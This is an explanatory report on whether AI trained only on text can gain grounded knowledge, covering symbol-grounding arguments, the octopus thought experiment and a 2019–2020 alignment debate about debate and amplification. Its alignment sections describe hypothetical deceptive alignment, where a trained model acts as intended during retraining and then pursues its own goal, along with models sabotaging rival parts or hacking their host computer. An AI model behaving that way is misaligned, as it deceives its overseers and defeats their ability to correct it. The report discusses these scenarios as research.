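# Whether AI systems trained on language alone can acquire grounded knowledge of the world

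## What language-only training and grounding mean

A language model is a neural network that learns, from very large amounts of text, to predict how a text continues. ChatGPT and its rivals run on such models. Some of these models were trained only on text, without images, sound or a body, yet they answer questions about kitchens, rivers and bruised knees. Researchers have not settled whether these models know something about kitchens and rivers or only about the words people use for them, which is a version of an old question in the philosophy of mind. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the field "deeply divided" on whether a model can understand what it reads and writes.

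If text carries enough information about the world, developers could train a highly capable AI system entirely on text, which people can read and check. If it doesn't, a system trained that way would lack some knowledge of the world, and its developers would want to know what was missing.

### How a language model learns

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) gives the example of "statistical relationship", which might become "stat", "istical" and "relationship". The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its behaviour) to make the token that actually came next slightly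 more probable in that context. The error on one token is its surprisal, −log P(w | c), where w is the actual token and c is the text before it. In base-2 logarithms, the surprisal is 1 bit for a token to which the model gave a probability of one half, and about 6.6 bits for one to which it gave 1 in 100.

Pretraining is this procedure repeated over a very large corpus. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, describe models such as GPT-3, which have more than 100 billion parameters and are trained on hundreds of billions of words from millions of web pages, hundreds of thousands of books, and all of English Wikipedia. Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers that nobody programs by hand. Tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

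A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. Researchers study them with probes, which are small classifiers or regressions trained separately to predict a chosen property from the activations. For example, a researcher could give a model the names of a thousand historical events, record the activations, and fit a regression to predict each event's year. If the regression also works on events left out of the fitting, the activations contain information about dates, though the model may or may not use it.

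In reinforcement learning, a system tries something and receives a score, called a reward, for the outcome. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Programs that play chess and Go at superhuman level learned largely in this way. The most familiar variant for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback. As Williams describes it, reviewers compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and that network's ratings serve as the reward for the language model.

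### Three ways to train on language alone

Training is language-only when the system observes only text, produces only text and is rewarded only for text. The simplest form is learning to predict the text in a corpus. This form is passive because the corpus is fixed before training begins and the model's outputs don't affect what text it receives next.

A system can also act in an environment where observations and actions are text, such as a text game. It reads that it is in a kitchen with a closed fridge, writes "open fridge", and reads what the fridge contains. The game program tracks the state of the kitchen and determines what each command does, so, unlike in corpus prediction, a wrong belief about the kitchen has consequences for the system.

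In the remaining form, a judge reads the system's text and rewards it. Human feedback works this way when the reviewers see only text. Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what their developers intend, have proposed two other methods of this kind for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. In debate, two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a weaker judge picks the winner. Researchers hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one, so that honest argument wins even when the judge could not have found the answer alone. In amplification, a human answers questions with help from a model, for instance by handing it parts of the question. The model then learns to give the resulting answers by itself, and the cycle repeats with the improved model as the helper.

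These forms reward different things, as a hypothetical case from Williams shows. Suppose that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, and that for a while hardly anyone hears of it. A model that completes "the capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" still correctly predicts what people write, but its answer is now false. Pretraining can measure only whether the prediction matches the text. A reviewer who had heard the news would mark the answer down, which would give the model information about Poland that was not in the statistics of the corpus. That information would still reach the model through text, but by way of a person who lives in the world. Reviewers who had not heard the news would reward the error.

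### The dictionary and the room

The classic statement of the worry, Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), predates language models. It discusses AI programs that manipulate symbols using explicit rules based only on the symbols' shapes. People can interpret the symbols as being about horses or hamburgers. Harnad asked how that meaning could belong to the system itself when it seemed to depend entirely on the people interpreting the symbols.

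Harnad's example is a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. The person looks up a string of characters, finds more characters, looks those up, and never arrives at what anything means. Learning Chinese this way as a second language would be very hard, though perhaps not hopeless. Codebreakers have managed something like it with ancient scripts, which Harnad explains by their already having a first language and experience of the world to draw on. He thinks learning Chinese this way as a first language would be impossible. He adds in a note that it would not help to have the whole of Chinese literature, all its computer programs, or anything else that can be written in symbols. This is close to a description of a modern training corpus, though he wrote it thirty years earlier.

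Harnad's own solution requires only some words to get their meaning from the senses. A person learns "horse" and "stripes" by learning which features of what she sees reliably identify them. She can then learn other words from descriptions. If she has never seen a zebra but hears that it is a horse with stripes, she could recognise one at first sight. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) observes that the regress of definitions stops once enough of the defining words are grounded, and examines how large that starting vocabulary has to be. Hardly anyone doubts that a creature with some sensory grounding can learn an enormous amount by reading. The dispute over language-only training is about whether a system can acquire grounded knowledge when it starts with no grounded words.

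There are two reasons not to apply the 1990 argument directly to language models. First, Harnad restricted it to models of the mind. If symbol systems alone could deliver all the performance that AI engineers want, he saw no reason to demand that their symbols have meaning of their own, although he suspected that grounding would bring gains, above all in robotics and machine vision. Second, he exempted neural networks and even proposed using them to connect names to sensory input. A language model is a neural network, but it has no sensory input. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore restate the puzzle for vectors, arguing that a model that relates lists of numbers only to other lists of numbers seems no better placed than the reader of the dictionary. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad admits surprise at how much ChatGPT can do but holds that it still lacks "direct sensorimotor grounding".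 He tries to explain its success by regularities that language shows at very large scale.

The other famous thought experiment is the Chinese room, from Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English rulebook. Chinese characters come in, he matches their shapes against the rules, and he passes other characters out. His answers look to readers outside like those of a native speaker, but he understands none of it. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. To the reply that a robot with a camera and legs would be different, he answers that some of the characters could come from a camera and others could drive motors, and the man would understand no more than before. The argument is therefore a poor guide to what language-only training leaves out, because if it succeeds, it applies equally to a computer-controlled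 robot with extensive experience of the physical world.

### Three senses of grounding

"Grounding" is the connection between a system's symbols or internal states and the things in the world they are about. Writers use the term for several such connections. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five, including links between words ("bachelor" to "unmarried"), the common understanding that speakers build up in conversation, and the link between a sentence and a database of facts. The senses that matter most for language-only training are reference, structural correspondence, and transfer to perception and action. One can be present without another, as the following example shows. A woman moves to a distant town and writes to her brother, who has never been there, that her street has a bakery three doors up from the post office and across from a church.

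**Reference** is the relation between a word or internal state and the particular thing it is about. When the brother writes back to ask whether the bakery opens on Sundays, he is asking about that bakery, although he has never seen it and may picture it wrongly. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, points out that people refer to Napoleon and electrons without having perceived either, because testimony, schooling and books pass the reference along. Researchers dispute whether a language model's use of a word can inherit reference this way. Rhee allows that models may have a derivative kind of reference. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) replies to such proposals that "inheritance is not possession", meaning that a model benefits from the results of human grounding but cannot ground anything itself.

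The relevant evidence is mostly a model's history, together with an argument about what reference requires. In Rhee's summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that an internal state refers to a thing in the world only if it carries information about that thing and has a selection history that gives it the function of carrying that information. They therefore attach importance to human feedback, which selects answers partly for being true. A high test score is only indirect evidence, since both sides expect fluent models to score well.

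**Structural correspondence** is a match between relations inside a model and relations among the things described. If the brother draws a map from the letters, and the order and spacing of his marks match those of the buildings, the map corresponds to the street. More exactly, there is a mapping f from internal states to things such that whenever states a and b stand in some relation R, the things f(a) and f(b) stand in a matching relation S. R and S may be different relations. In a rat's brain, for example, cells that respond to neighbouring places have strong connections to each other, so strength of connection corresponds to nearness.

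Probes can detect such a match, but Williams warns that matches are easy to find. Distances among states in a frog's brain might happen to mirror distances among asteroids in another galaxy, and nobody would conclude that the frog represents asteroids. The problem is subtler with language models, whose internal states may match the statistics of how people use words, and match the world only because those statistics do. Williams requires that the system use the match, and that its success depend on how good the match is. The brother's map meets this requirement if he gives correct directions because of it.

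Researchers test whether a model uses a relation among its internal states by changing those states and observing the output. Williams describes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who found that a model produced "Warsaw" as the capital of Poland by adding a particular vector to its activations. When they added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, its output shifted from "China" towards "Beijing" and from "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. This is decent evidence that the model uses a relation among its activations, but it doesn't show whether that relation concerns cities or the way people write about them.

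**Transfer to perception and action** means that a system can use what it learned from text, with little further training, once someone connects it to sensors or motors. In the example, the brother steps off the train, finds the post office, walks up three doors and buys bread. To test for this kind of transfer, researchers can attach a text-trained model to a camera or a robot, measure how much extra training it needs, and compare it with a model that was not trained on the text. But the brother, like Harnad's codebreaker, starts with relevant experience. He has been in other towns and knows what a post office looks like, so he only needed the letters to learn how this town is laid out. A reader who had never seen a building might have a perfect map and be unable to match any mark on it to anything in front of him.

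### Interaction and embodiment

Critics of language-only training sometimes say that a system lacks grounding when they mean that it lacks a body or any chance to act, which are separate complaints. Interaction is a loop in which a system's outputs change what it observes next. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, treat this loop as what makes a system an agent and point out that it can run entirely on data. A chess program and a system playing the text game with the fridge both have this loop. A model trained on captioned photographs receives visual input but does not have the loop. Embodiment is having a body through which to sense and act in space. Ma and Narayanan, who hold that a system can have grounding without a body, reserve the word "embodiment" for presence in the physical world. Many other researchers also count a simulated body in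 a simulated room, as this report does.

### Where language stops

The word "language" doesn't set a clear limit on training data. A text corpus contains computer code, which does something definite when a machine runs it. It can also contain descriptions of photographs and tables of temperatures that an instrument logged and no person put into words. Any digital file, including a photograph, can be written as a string of characters, so a rule that admits anything in text format excludes nothing. A stricter rule would admit only what people wrote for other people to read. This would better fit the spirit of the dictionary example, but it would exclude a good part of what real models train on.

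Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) show in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* how gradual the shift from language-only training to grounding can be. They trained small models from scratch on transcripts of adults talking with children, in which annotators had noted what was going on ("dog is barking"). They gave each word one token in the notes and an unrelated token in speech, so the models could not match the two by spelling. They measured grounding as a drop in surprisal, meaning how much more probable the spoken "book" became when the notes mentioned a book than when they mentioned, say, a toy. Transformers, the usual architecture for language models, learned the connection to a degree that simple co-occurrence of the words could not fully explain, while LSTMs, an older type of network, did not learn it.

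So far everything was text, with the annotators' notes standing in for the world. Wu and colleagues then replaced the notes with picture captions, and later with vectors that a separate vision network had computed from the pictures, and saw similar trends. Someone who accepts the vectors as grounding but not the notes has to explain the relevant difference between them. The obvious candidate is that the person who wrote the notes had already seen the object and chosen the word "book". Some participants in the 2019–2020 discussion were willing to count images in vector form as language too.

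## The 2019–2020 proposal to train advanced AI on language

Alignment researchers came to consider language-only training by asking whether safe methods would cost more than unsafe ones. Around 2019, several were working on what Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, calls prosaic AI alignment. They assumed that developers might reach human-level AI by scaling up existing methods, and looked for ways to make those methods safe. Debate and amplification are both part of this work. A safe method also has to be competitive, meaning it produces systems about as capable as the unsafe alternatives, at about the same cost. Otherwise, less careful developers may build the more powerful systems anyway.

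### Kokotajlo's dilemma

Kokotajlo (2019), in *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, argued that safety methods like debate would be hard to make both safe and competitive. He conjectured that the most capable systems will combine the best available algorithms, training objectives, and data or environments, and that leaving out any of these will greatly reduce capability. In his example, the best known route to general intelligence is to evolve giant neural networks across a varied collection of video games. The networks reach the level of a dog one year, a chimpanzee two years later, and a person with an IQ of 80 two years after that.

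A developer in that world could use the best algorithms, but not the video games, to train a system from scratch to win debates in front of human judges. By the conjecture, this system would be much worse at finding the truth than one that had played the games, if it could debate complex topics at all.

Alternatively, the developer could train a system on the video games and then retrain it to debate. This system would be capable, but it might already have learned unintended goals from the games. Kokotajlo feared that it would be a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, which may differ from the one its developers intended. A mesa-optimizer that understood its situation might act as its developers wanted during retraining, win its debates, and then pursue its own objective after release. Alignment researchers call this deceptive alignment.

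Kokotajlo added that a safe method can be uncompetitive because it costs more or because it arrives later. The delay worried him more, because developers could build powerful unsafe systems before anyone knew how to build a safe one.

### Hubinger's bet

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who had worked with Christiano at OpenAI, agreed in the comments on Kokotajlo's post that the problem was real. He wrote that supporters of amplification and debate are betting that language modelling alone will get them everything they need at a competitive cost. He thought they were probably right, but said that they seldom made the assumption explicit. Later in the thread, he restated the assumption as the claim that language is a rich enough environment to be the only training data for the first system of this kind.

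These two claims differ because language modelling has a specific objective, predicting text, while training on language allows other objectives, such as winning the text game with the fridge from the previous section. Christiano's objections depend on this difference.

If Hubinger was right, the dilemma is much less serious. Debate did badly in the video-game world because a model could learn something from the games that it could not learn from debates. Amplification trains a model to predict what a person would write, so if predicting text is also the best route to capable AI, a developer gives up little by using amplification from the start. But Kokotajlo pointed out that even then, the developer would need to train on the whole internet rather than a collection of debate transcripts, and that a model trained to predict the internet might be hard to retrain safely.

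### Why language might be enough

Hubinger's main reason is that language has enough structure for a system to learn from it any kind of high-level thinking that developers might want. He didn't explain how anyone would measure this structure, and readers of the thread asked for details. One asked whether a sufficient model would have to pass a strong text-based Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Another suggested that the model would have to translate between descriptions and maps. Given the sentence "the red rose is in the corner", it could find the rose on a map of the room, and given the map, it could produce the sentence. The model would then be using structural correspondence, as the brother does when he gives directions from his map of the street. But the suggestion only describes what a good model would do, and provides no reason to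 expect that training on text would produce one.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) later made a fuller argument in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, which compares a training corpus to the output of a camera. A camera turns the state of the world into images, and the people who write web pages, together with the software that collects and filters them, turn it into text. A model needs some internal account of what is in front of the lens to predict a camera's next frame well. They argue that it likewise needs some account of a person's surroundings to predict what that person will write, because what people write depends heavily on what is going on around them.

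They don't expect this account to be complete, since modelling remote parts of the world in more detail improves the predictions less and less. They also accept that developers can't get something out of the model if it could never have been observed in a way that put it into the corpus. The argument makes it likely that a good text predictor learns something about the world. Experiments are needed to find out how much it learns, which depends on how often a mistake about the world leads to a mistake about the next word.

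Hubinger conceded from the start that language would leave some abilities out, but his next reason is that developers won't need them. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) judged that imitating human language would probably be competitive for general-purpose decision-making and other intellectual work, but not for fine motor control. The method therefore works only if the main economic uses of advanced AI are intellectual. That is a forecast about demand, which nobody can test by looking at what models learn from text. Hubinger was less sure of it in a July 2020 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI*, where he asked whether a system that only answers questions could compete in what might be a very competitive market.

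He also argued that if the main purpose of the first highly advanced system is to help build the second, it has to be good at AI research, which he regarded as the kind of intellectual task that language can teach. Kokotajlo could see how developers would give this job to an agent, but found it hard to picture what they would do with a very good text predictor. Hubinger replied in the same thread that amplification and debate aim to produce an oracle, meaning a system that answers arbitrary questions, and that developers could ask it how to build the next AI.

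In his overview, Hubinger gives a lot of weight to whether the first advanced system could help to align its successor. One of the eleven proposals is to train a system only on science, engineering and mathematics, and to keep it from modelling people. He grants that such a system might cure diseases, but marks it down because it couldn't help with alignment. By that standard, a corpus full of human conversation has an advantage over many richer sources of data about the physical world. But the standard is only as sound as the forecast of how the first advanced system will be used. A company that wanted its system to run warehouses would rank the same training methods differently.

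His last reason is that the form of amplification he preferred is a language-modelling problem, so general improvements in language models should improve it too. He compared it to a safety plan that requires "an image classifier" and so benefits from each new generation of image classifiers. A plan that requires one particular network design, by contrast, goes out of date when a better design appears. In the interview he cited the success of GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's language models of 2019 and 2020, as grounds for optimism, but said that nobody really knew how competitive the training would be.

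This reason concerns what Hubinger calls training competitiveness, which is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could train a system this way without losing that lead. He distinguishes it from performance competitiveness, which is whether the finished system could do the things people want advanced AI for. Improvements in language modelling reduce the resources needed for training and make the imitation closer, but they can't make the system better than what it imitates, which for amplification is an imaginary group of people.

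### A tree of people consulting one another

Hubinger favoured imitative amplification, in which the model M learns to imitate the answers of a human who has M's help. Amp(M) denotes the human and M together.

Suppose someone asks whether a town should replace its bridge. The human asks M how long the old bridge will last, what a new one would cost, and how much traffic to expect, and then combines the answers. M learns to give the combined answer directly. Next time, M's answers to the smaller questions will be as good as those of a human who had help.

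If training went perfectly, M would match its target on every question, so M = Amp(M). Substituting Amp(M) for the M in brackets gives M = Amp(Amp(M)), and the substitution can be repeated without end. M would then give the answers of a human who consults a human, who consults another human, and so on. Christiano named this structure HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". If each person asks three questions, a tree with four levels below the top contains 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 people, and one with ten contains 88,573. Hubinger notes that training would reach HCH exactly only with unlimited data, an infinitely large model and unlimited time.

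HCH is the basis of Hubinger's safety argument. A training procedure scores a model by its loss, where lower is better. He calls a loss function "outer aligned at optimum" if every model that reaches the lowest possible loss is at least trying to do what people want. No real model reaches that minimum, but he thought the property useful because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking the goal once people optimize hard for it. If the models with the lowest possible loss are trying to do what people want, harder training is less likely to lead away from that goal, although it can still go wrong along the way.

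Imitative amplification ends in a tree of people, and researchers can choose the people, write their instructions, and reason about how they would interact. In a perfect debate, by contrast, superhuman debaters exchange whatever strings of text are most likely to sway a human judge, and Hubinger saw no good way to work out what those would be. Honest answers win only if honesty is the best strategy. In his overview, he raised the possibility that some positions are harder to defend for reasons unrelated to their truth, such as having more parts for an opponent to attack. In the interview, he called debate "a trickier equilibrium to analyze", because it is unclear whether people who hear all the best arguments and counterarguments reach the right conclusion.

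Debate has an advantage over HCH in power. Hubinger cited a proof that arbitrarily strong debaters who can cross-examine each other can convince a judge with limited computing time of the right answer to any problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long to check. In his account, HCH has no such guarantee. It can solve a hard problem only if the people in it can break the problem into easier ones, so it would fail on any problem that needs an insight no such division supplies. Hubinger doubted that the proof matters much in practice, since no real debater is arbitrarily strong.

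Other researchers questioned whether imitative amplification is as safe at its optimum as Hubinger believed. One pointed out that two models can give identical answers while one of them also hacks the computer it runs on. If the loss depends only on the answers, both models can reach the optimal loss, l*, so the loss is not aligned at its optimum. Hubinger replied that he would count every channel through which a model affects the world as part of its output. This repairs the definition, but developers who use it would have to score channels they may not know about.

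Another critic observed that human society is also made of people, and often does things that no sensible individual would choose. This seems the more serious objection. Researchers know how HCH is built, but nobody has seen what 88,573 people would conclude by passing written questions up and down a tree. A third critic noted that anyone can make HCH safe by telling its members to answer only simple arithmetic questions, so a claim that it is safe means little without specifying how capable it is. Hubinger accepted the point and said he meant that a tree of carefully instructed people is more likely to be uncompetitive than unsafe.

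The safety argument favours imitation over other objectives, but it gives no reason to limit the training data to text. HCH is a known optimum because the model imitates people, and people can look at a photograph before they answer.

### What "language" includes

Hubinger saw this, writing in the 2019 thread that it was "obviously fine" for language data to contain images. In a January 2020 post, he argued that language is probably a rich enough dataset for training an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks), at least for the uses he expected. He later edited the sentence to say that "language" also covers embedded images, videos and so on. His May 2020 overview uses the same definition.

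The edit removes the part of the claim that Harnad's dictionary example challenges. A system that learns from captioned photographs can connect "zebra" to images as well as to other words. If such a system succeeded, that would support the edited claim but would not show whether text alone would have been enough. By 2023, Hubinger and colleagues were using "language model" to include models that handle images and video, and they described these models' cameras as wider than a text-only model's. They also assumed, for the sake of discussion, that the cameras are as extensive as possible and that developers could, for example, predict the view of a researcher's desk.

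The edited claim is still substantive because it excludes action. A system trained this way would see recordings of people pouring tea, but would never pour any or find out what happens when it tilts the pot too far. It would also not receive rewards for outcomes in a simulated world. Hubinger therefore conceded that a first advanced AI may need to see, but still denied that it needs a body or needs to learn by trial and error in an environment.

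The words "and so on" make even this boundary uncertain. A log of the forces in a robot's joints is also a data file, which a developer could embed in a document as easily as a video. If such logs count as language, the claim excludes almost no data. Hubinger presumably meant something narrower, since he did not expect his method to teach fine motor control.

### Christiano's objections

Christiano, whose work on amplification Hubinger was building on, did not accept the bet. In the same thread, he was sceptical that language modelling would be competitive if it means maximising the log probability of naturally occurring text or of human demonstrations. This is the same as minimising surprisal, the error measure from the previous section, so his doubt covers both ordinary pretraining and imitative amplification. He had no strong view on whether developers could manage with language data alone,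 instead of feeding in images and producing motor commands, so his disagreement with Hubinger was mainly about the training objective.

Hubinger largely conceded this point. He agreed with the doubt about plain imitation, but thought some form of active learning might be enough without full reinforcement learning. In active learning, the training procedure picks out the most useful examples instead of working through a fixed list. This would answer a common complaint about imitation, that it treats important and trivial examples alike. Developers could also give more weight to the important ones, and a perfect imitator would still have the lowest loss.

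Whether such measures are enough depends on whether advanced AI has to learn to pursue goals by trial and error. Hubinger's overview leaves that open. He writes that if anything powerful requires reinforcement learning, it doesn't matter that language modelling is cheaper. But he suggests that a model might learn to pursue goals by imitating people who already can. He was not relying on imitation alone, since the overview also includes proposals that add reinforcement learning to amplification, one as part of the same objective and one alongside amplification.

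Christiano also asked why using other kinds of data would be so bad. If developers can fine-tune a language model on further objectives, they can do the same with another kind of model, for example by training an agent and a question-answerer together. Amplification and debate would then not depend on language being sufficient. Developers have since gone well beyond text in both data and objectives.

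Hubinger answered by pointing to the safety benefit of knowing the optimum. This is a reasonable answer for imitative amplification, but by his own account nobody knows the optimum of debate. Debate therefore lacks this benefit, and Christiano's objection still applies to it. If text turned out to leave out something important, developers could also train the debaters on other data, which would make the method less simple but would not remove any existing guarantee.

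### Whether predicting text produces an agent

Another commenter, John Maxwell, suggested a different way out of the dilemma. He thought AGI would come from unsupervised learning, where a system learns from raw data without labels or rewards, and that a system trained this way might not become an agent. If the most capable systems only predict, they have no goals of their own to conceal, and developers can retrain them to debate without much danger.

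Kokotajlo had no firm argument that text prediction would produce agents, but he listed several ways in which it might:

- Agent-like designs are simple and powerful. Someone can insert almost any goal and the design will make progress on it, even in a complex environment where a list of rules would grow unmanageably long. Training on a hard and general prediction task might therefore arrive at an agent.
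- Part of the network might give up a little accuracy now in return for more influence over later updates, perhaps by sabotaging rival parts. Training would then favour parts that behave strategically.
- To predict what a person will write, the model might simulate that person deciding what to write. The simulated person might realise what was going on and cooperate until training was over.

He added a variant of the last of these, Christiano's argument that a perfect predictor might contain deceptive optimisers. Hubinger notes that this argument relies on a limit no computer can reach, so real predictors might not have the problem.

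Maxwell replied that these were mostly ways for agency to appear by accident, which developers might be able to prevent without losing much performance. Kokotajlo's post had made a much stronger claim, that competitive safety methods must deliberately create misaligned mesa-optimizers. To support that claim, Kokotajlo would have to show that avoiding agent-like computation seriously reduces performance, and Maxwell suggested a threshold of more than 20%. Maxwell found the simulated person one of the more plausible scenarios, but thought developers could deal with it.

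Kokotajlo accepted the criticism and edited his post to say that the dilemma doesn't really arise if training on text prediction reliably produces non-agents, which he doubted but hoped was true. In a later, undated update, he conceded that his doubt had been too strong. He wrote that pretrained models had turned out fine in practice and were probably neither agents nor aware of their situation, though they might become dangerously agentic in the limit.

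The update is one researcher's judgement about the models he had seen, and it covers only pretraining. Maxwell's case for safety doesn't extend to later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for achieving things. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues argued that prediction is the easiest objective to train for safely, but they still listed a deceptive, power-seeking agent among the things a powerful language model might turn out to be. The update also doesn't bear on the sufficiency claim, because a text predictor could be harmless and still know too little about the world to be useful.

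### Where the proposal sits among the alternatives

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, later proposed six axes for comparing the methods in Hubinger's overview. One is how "language-based" a method is, or how much it relies on natural language for interaction. Ngo rated debate as heavily language-based, and amplification as the same in practice. He put training on science and mathematics problems near the other end. Another axis is how "environment-dependent" a method is, or how much depends on the choice of training environments or datasets, apart from the human supervision. He rated the science and mathematics proposal high on this axis, along with a proposal to train many agents together in a simulated world, and everything else lower.

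The proposal to train on language is therefore high on the first axis and fairly low on the second. But Ngo's language axis concerns the medium in which people and systems communicate, while Hubinger's claim is about what systems learn from, which belongs on the environment axis. Two systems that learned from video, robots and games would still count as heavily language-based if they debated entirely in writing.

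On that axis, the low rating makes sense if human supervision supplies most of what the system learns. It makes less sense for a debater that gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, because the debater would then lack whatever knowledge the corpus lacks. Ngo himself strongly agreed that training with less supervision and more dependence on the environment would become increasingly relevant. Developers who train systems this way need to know what a system can learn in each environment that it can't learn in the others, as in Kokotajlo's example of the debater that had never played the video games.

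## The octopus thought experiment and proofs about meaning from text

The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. They were objecting to claims that models such as BERT and GPT-2 "understand" language. If they are right, more text and larger models won't help, because text lacks what a system needs to learn meaning. Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, traces the dispute to a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018.

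Bender and Koller use "form" to mean any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation M, a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to convey. To understand e is to work out i. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns an actual window, which is outside language. Intents can also concern abstract things, such as bank accounts or computer files.

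Bender and Koller separate intent from standing meaning, which is what an expression contributes in every context. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the standing meaning involves an emperor, but the photographer wants a pose with one hand inside the coat. The listener works this out by knowing the situation and guessing what the speaker has in mind. Bender and Koller hold that a system trained on form alone can learn neither standing meanings nor intents.

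### The octopus on the cable

In the octopus thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but is very good at finding statistical patterns. In time, O can predict B's replies accurately. Then O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

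O manages small talk well enough, since A mostly wants company. Next, A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks B how it went. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to and can't build the catapult, so it answers "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did in similar exchanges. A may accept this reply, but only because she supplies its meaning herself. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O has nothing useful to say, and Bender and Koller expect A to discover the deception at this point.

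Bender and Koller tested GPT-2 on the thought experiment's bear question. When they gave it a more elaborate version, one of its first five answers was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals". Four of the five completions gave wrong numbers (seven, six, ten and five), and the other gave no number. Bender and Koller thought no pure language model could do this sum, but they were wrong. GPT-3, a text predictor from the same year as their paper, could reliably add two-digit numbers after a few worked examples in its prompt.

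The bear story also leaves the cause of O's failure unclear. O has only heard two castaways chatting. If they never discussed bears, a person who spoke perfect English but knew nothing about bears would struggle too. An octopus with access to the internet would have read survival guides. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text is irrelevant, since O can listen for as long as he likes. But more years of the same conversation would not cover a wider range of subjects. They add that people always have new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This is true only of a learner that memorises, since a short procedure can cover infinitely many cases, as it does in addition.

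The catapult example supports their argument better. It is hard to see how reading alone would prepare O to pick a coconut out of a pile of objects, so what O has learned does not transfer to perception and action. But A could ask by telegraph whether a longer arm would throw the coconut further, and O could answer if his internal states matched the relations among the catapult's parts. The story assumes that O has learned no such correspondence. Finding out whether a text-trained system can learn one requires experiments.

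### What the argument assumes

The argument can be stated without the octopus as three premises: meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language, a language model's training data contain only form, and form alone doesn't carry enough information to recover that relation.

Bender and Koller offer their account of meaning as a working definition and made it as general as they could. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) connects it to a distinction, in the tradition of the philosopher Paul Grice, between what an expression means in a language and what a speaker means by it on a particular occasion. A critic could argue that a model learns the first kind of meaning without the second. But Bender and Koller think that the first kind also connects language to things outside it, so the critic would have to deny this or show that text supplies the connection.

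The claim that the data contain only form is less secure. In another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, developers train a model on all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and then ask it to predict a program's output. The model has never seen a program's inputs and outputs. Colleagues pointed out that GitHub contains many unit tests, short pieces of code that specify what another piece should output for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from unit tests, but they say that its developers would first have to equip it to recognise them, and that it would then have partial grounding as well as form. Web text contains a lot of comparable material, such as exam questions with answer keys and recipes with comments from people who tried them. If that also counts as partial grounding, the argument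 applies more to an idealised corpus than to the ones developers use.

Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much information form carries. Bender and Koller appeal to the way children learn. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German. English-learning infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from brief interactions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from television or radio. These findings show what children need, and a machine that reads billions of words may need something else. Since television has pictures, the findings also suggest that the children lacked a person who responded to them. If this carries over to machines, developers should add interaction before photographs.

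Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive Turing test. Ma and Narayanan cite a 2025 finding by Jones and Bergen that language models pass the Turing test, and treat it as proof that a system can predict language without grounding. The models might still fail a more sensitive test, and developers usually give chatbots further training after text prediction, so the finding doesn't refute the prediction. But the finding does make it harder to assume that A would find O out.

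One can also maintain the argument when text-trained systems succeed. Bender and Koller discuss systems that learn to translate from separate bodies of text in two languages, without any translated pairs. If these became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, they write, one might conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Someone who says this about every task no longer predicts that text-trained systems will fail, only that their success won't come from grasping meaning. Hubinger's bet is about what such systems can do, so only the prediction of failure conflicts with it. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021) knew of no definitive reason why models trained this way could never achieve understanding, though they did not think it obvious that such models could.

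### Conceptual roles and inherited reference

Piantadosi and Hill, in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), argue that important aspects of meaning come from conceptual role, which is how the internal states that go with a word relate to other internal states. They reject the idea that meaning has to be a link to the world. Their view is appealing for a word like "Tuesday", which names nothing anyone can point to. Someone who knows that Tuesday follows Monday, that it comes every seven days, and not to visit a shop that day if it closes on Tuesdays seems to know what the word means, and O could learn all of that from the cable.

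Floridi, Jia and Tohmé object in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that human conceptual roles rest on sensory experience and social practice, so a model that reproduces the relations between concepts doesn't get the same meaning. Their objection is more convincing for "sour" than for "Tuesday". Relations alone may also fit more than one subject. If someone swaps east and west throughout a description of an imaginary town, every distance stays the same. Further facts in a text may rule out some of these swaps, but it is unclear whether enough text would rule out all of them.

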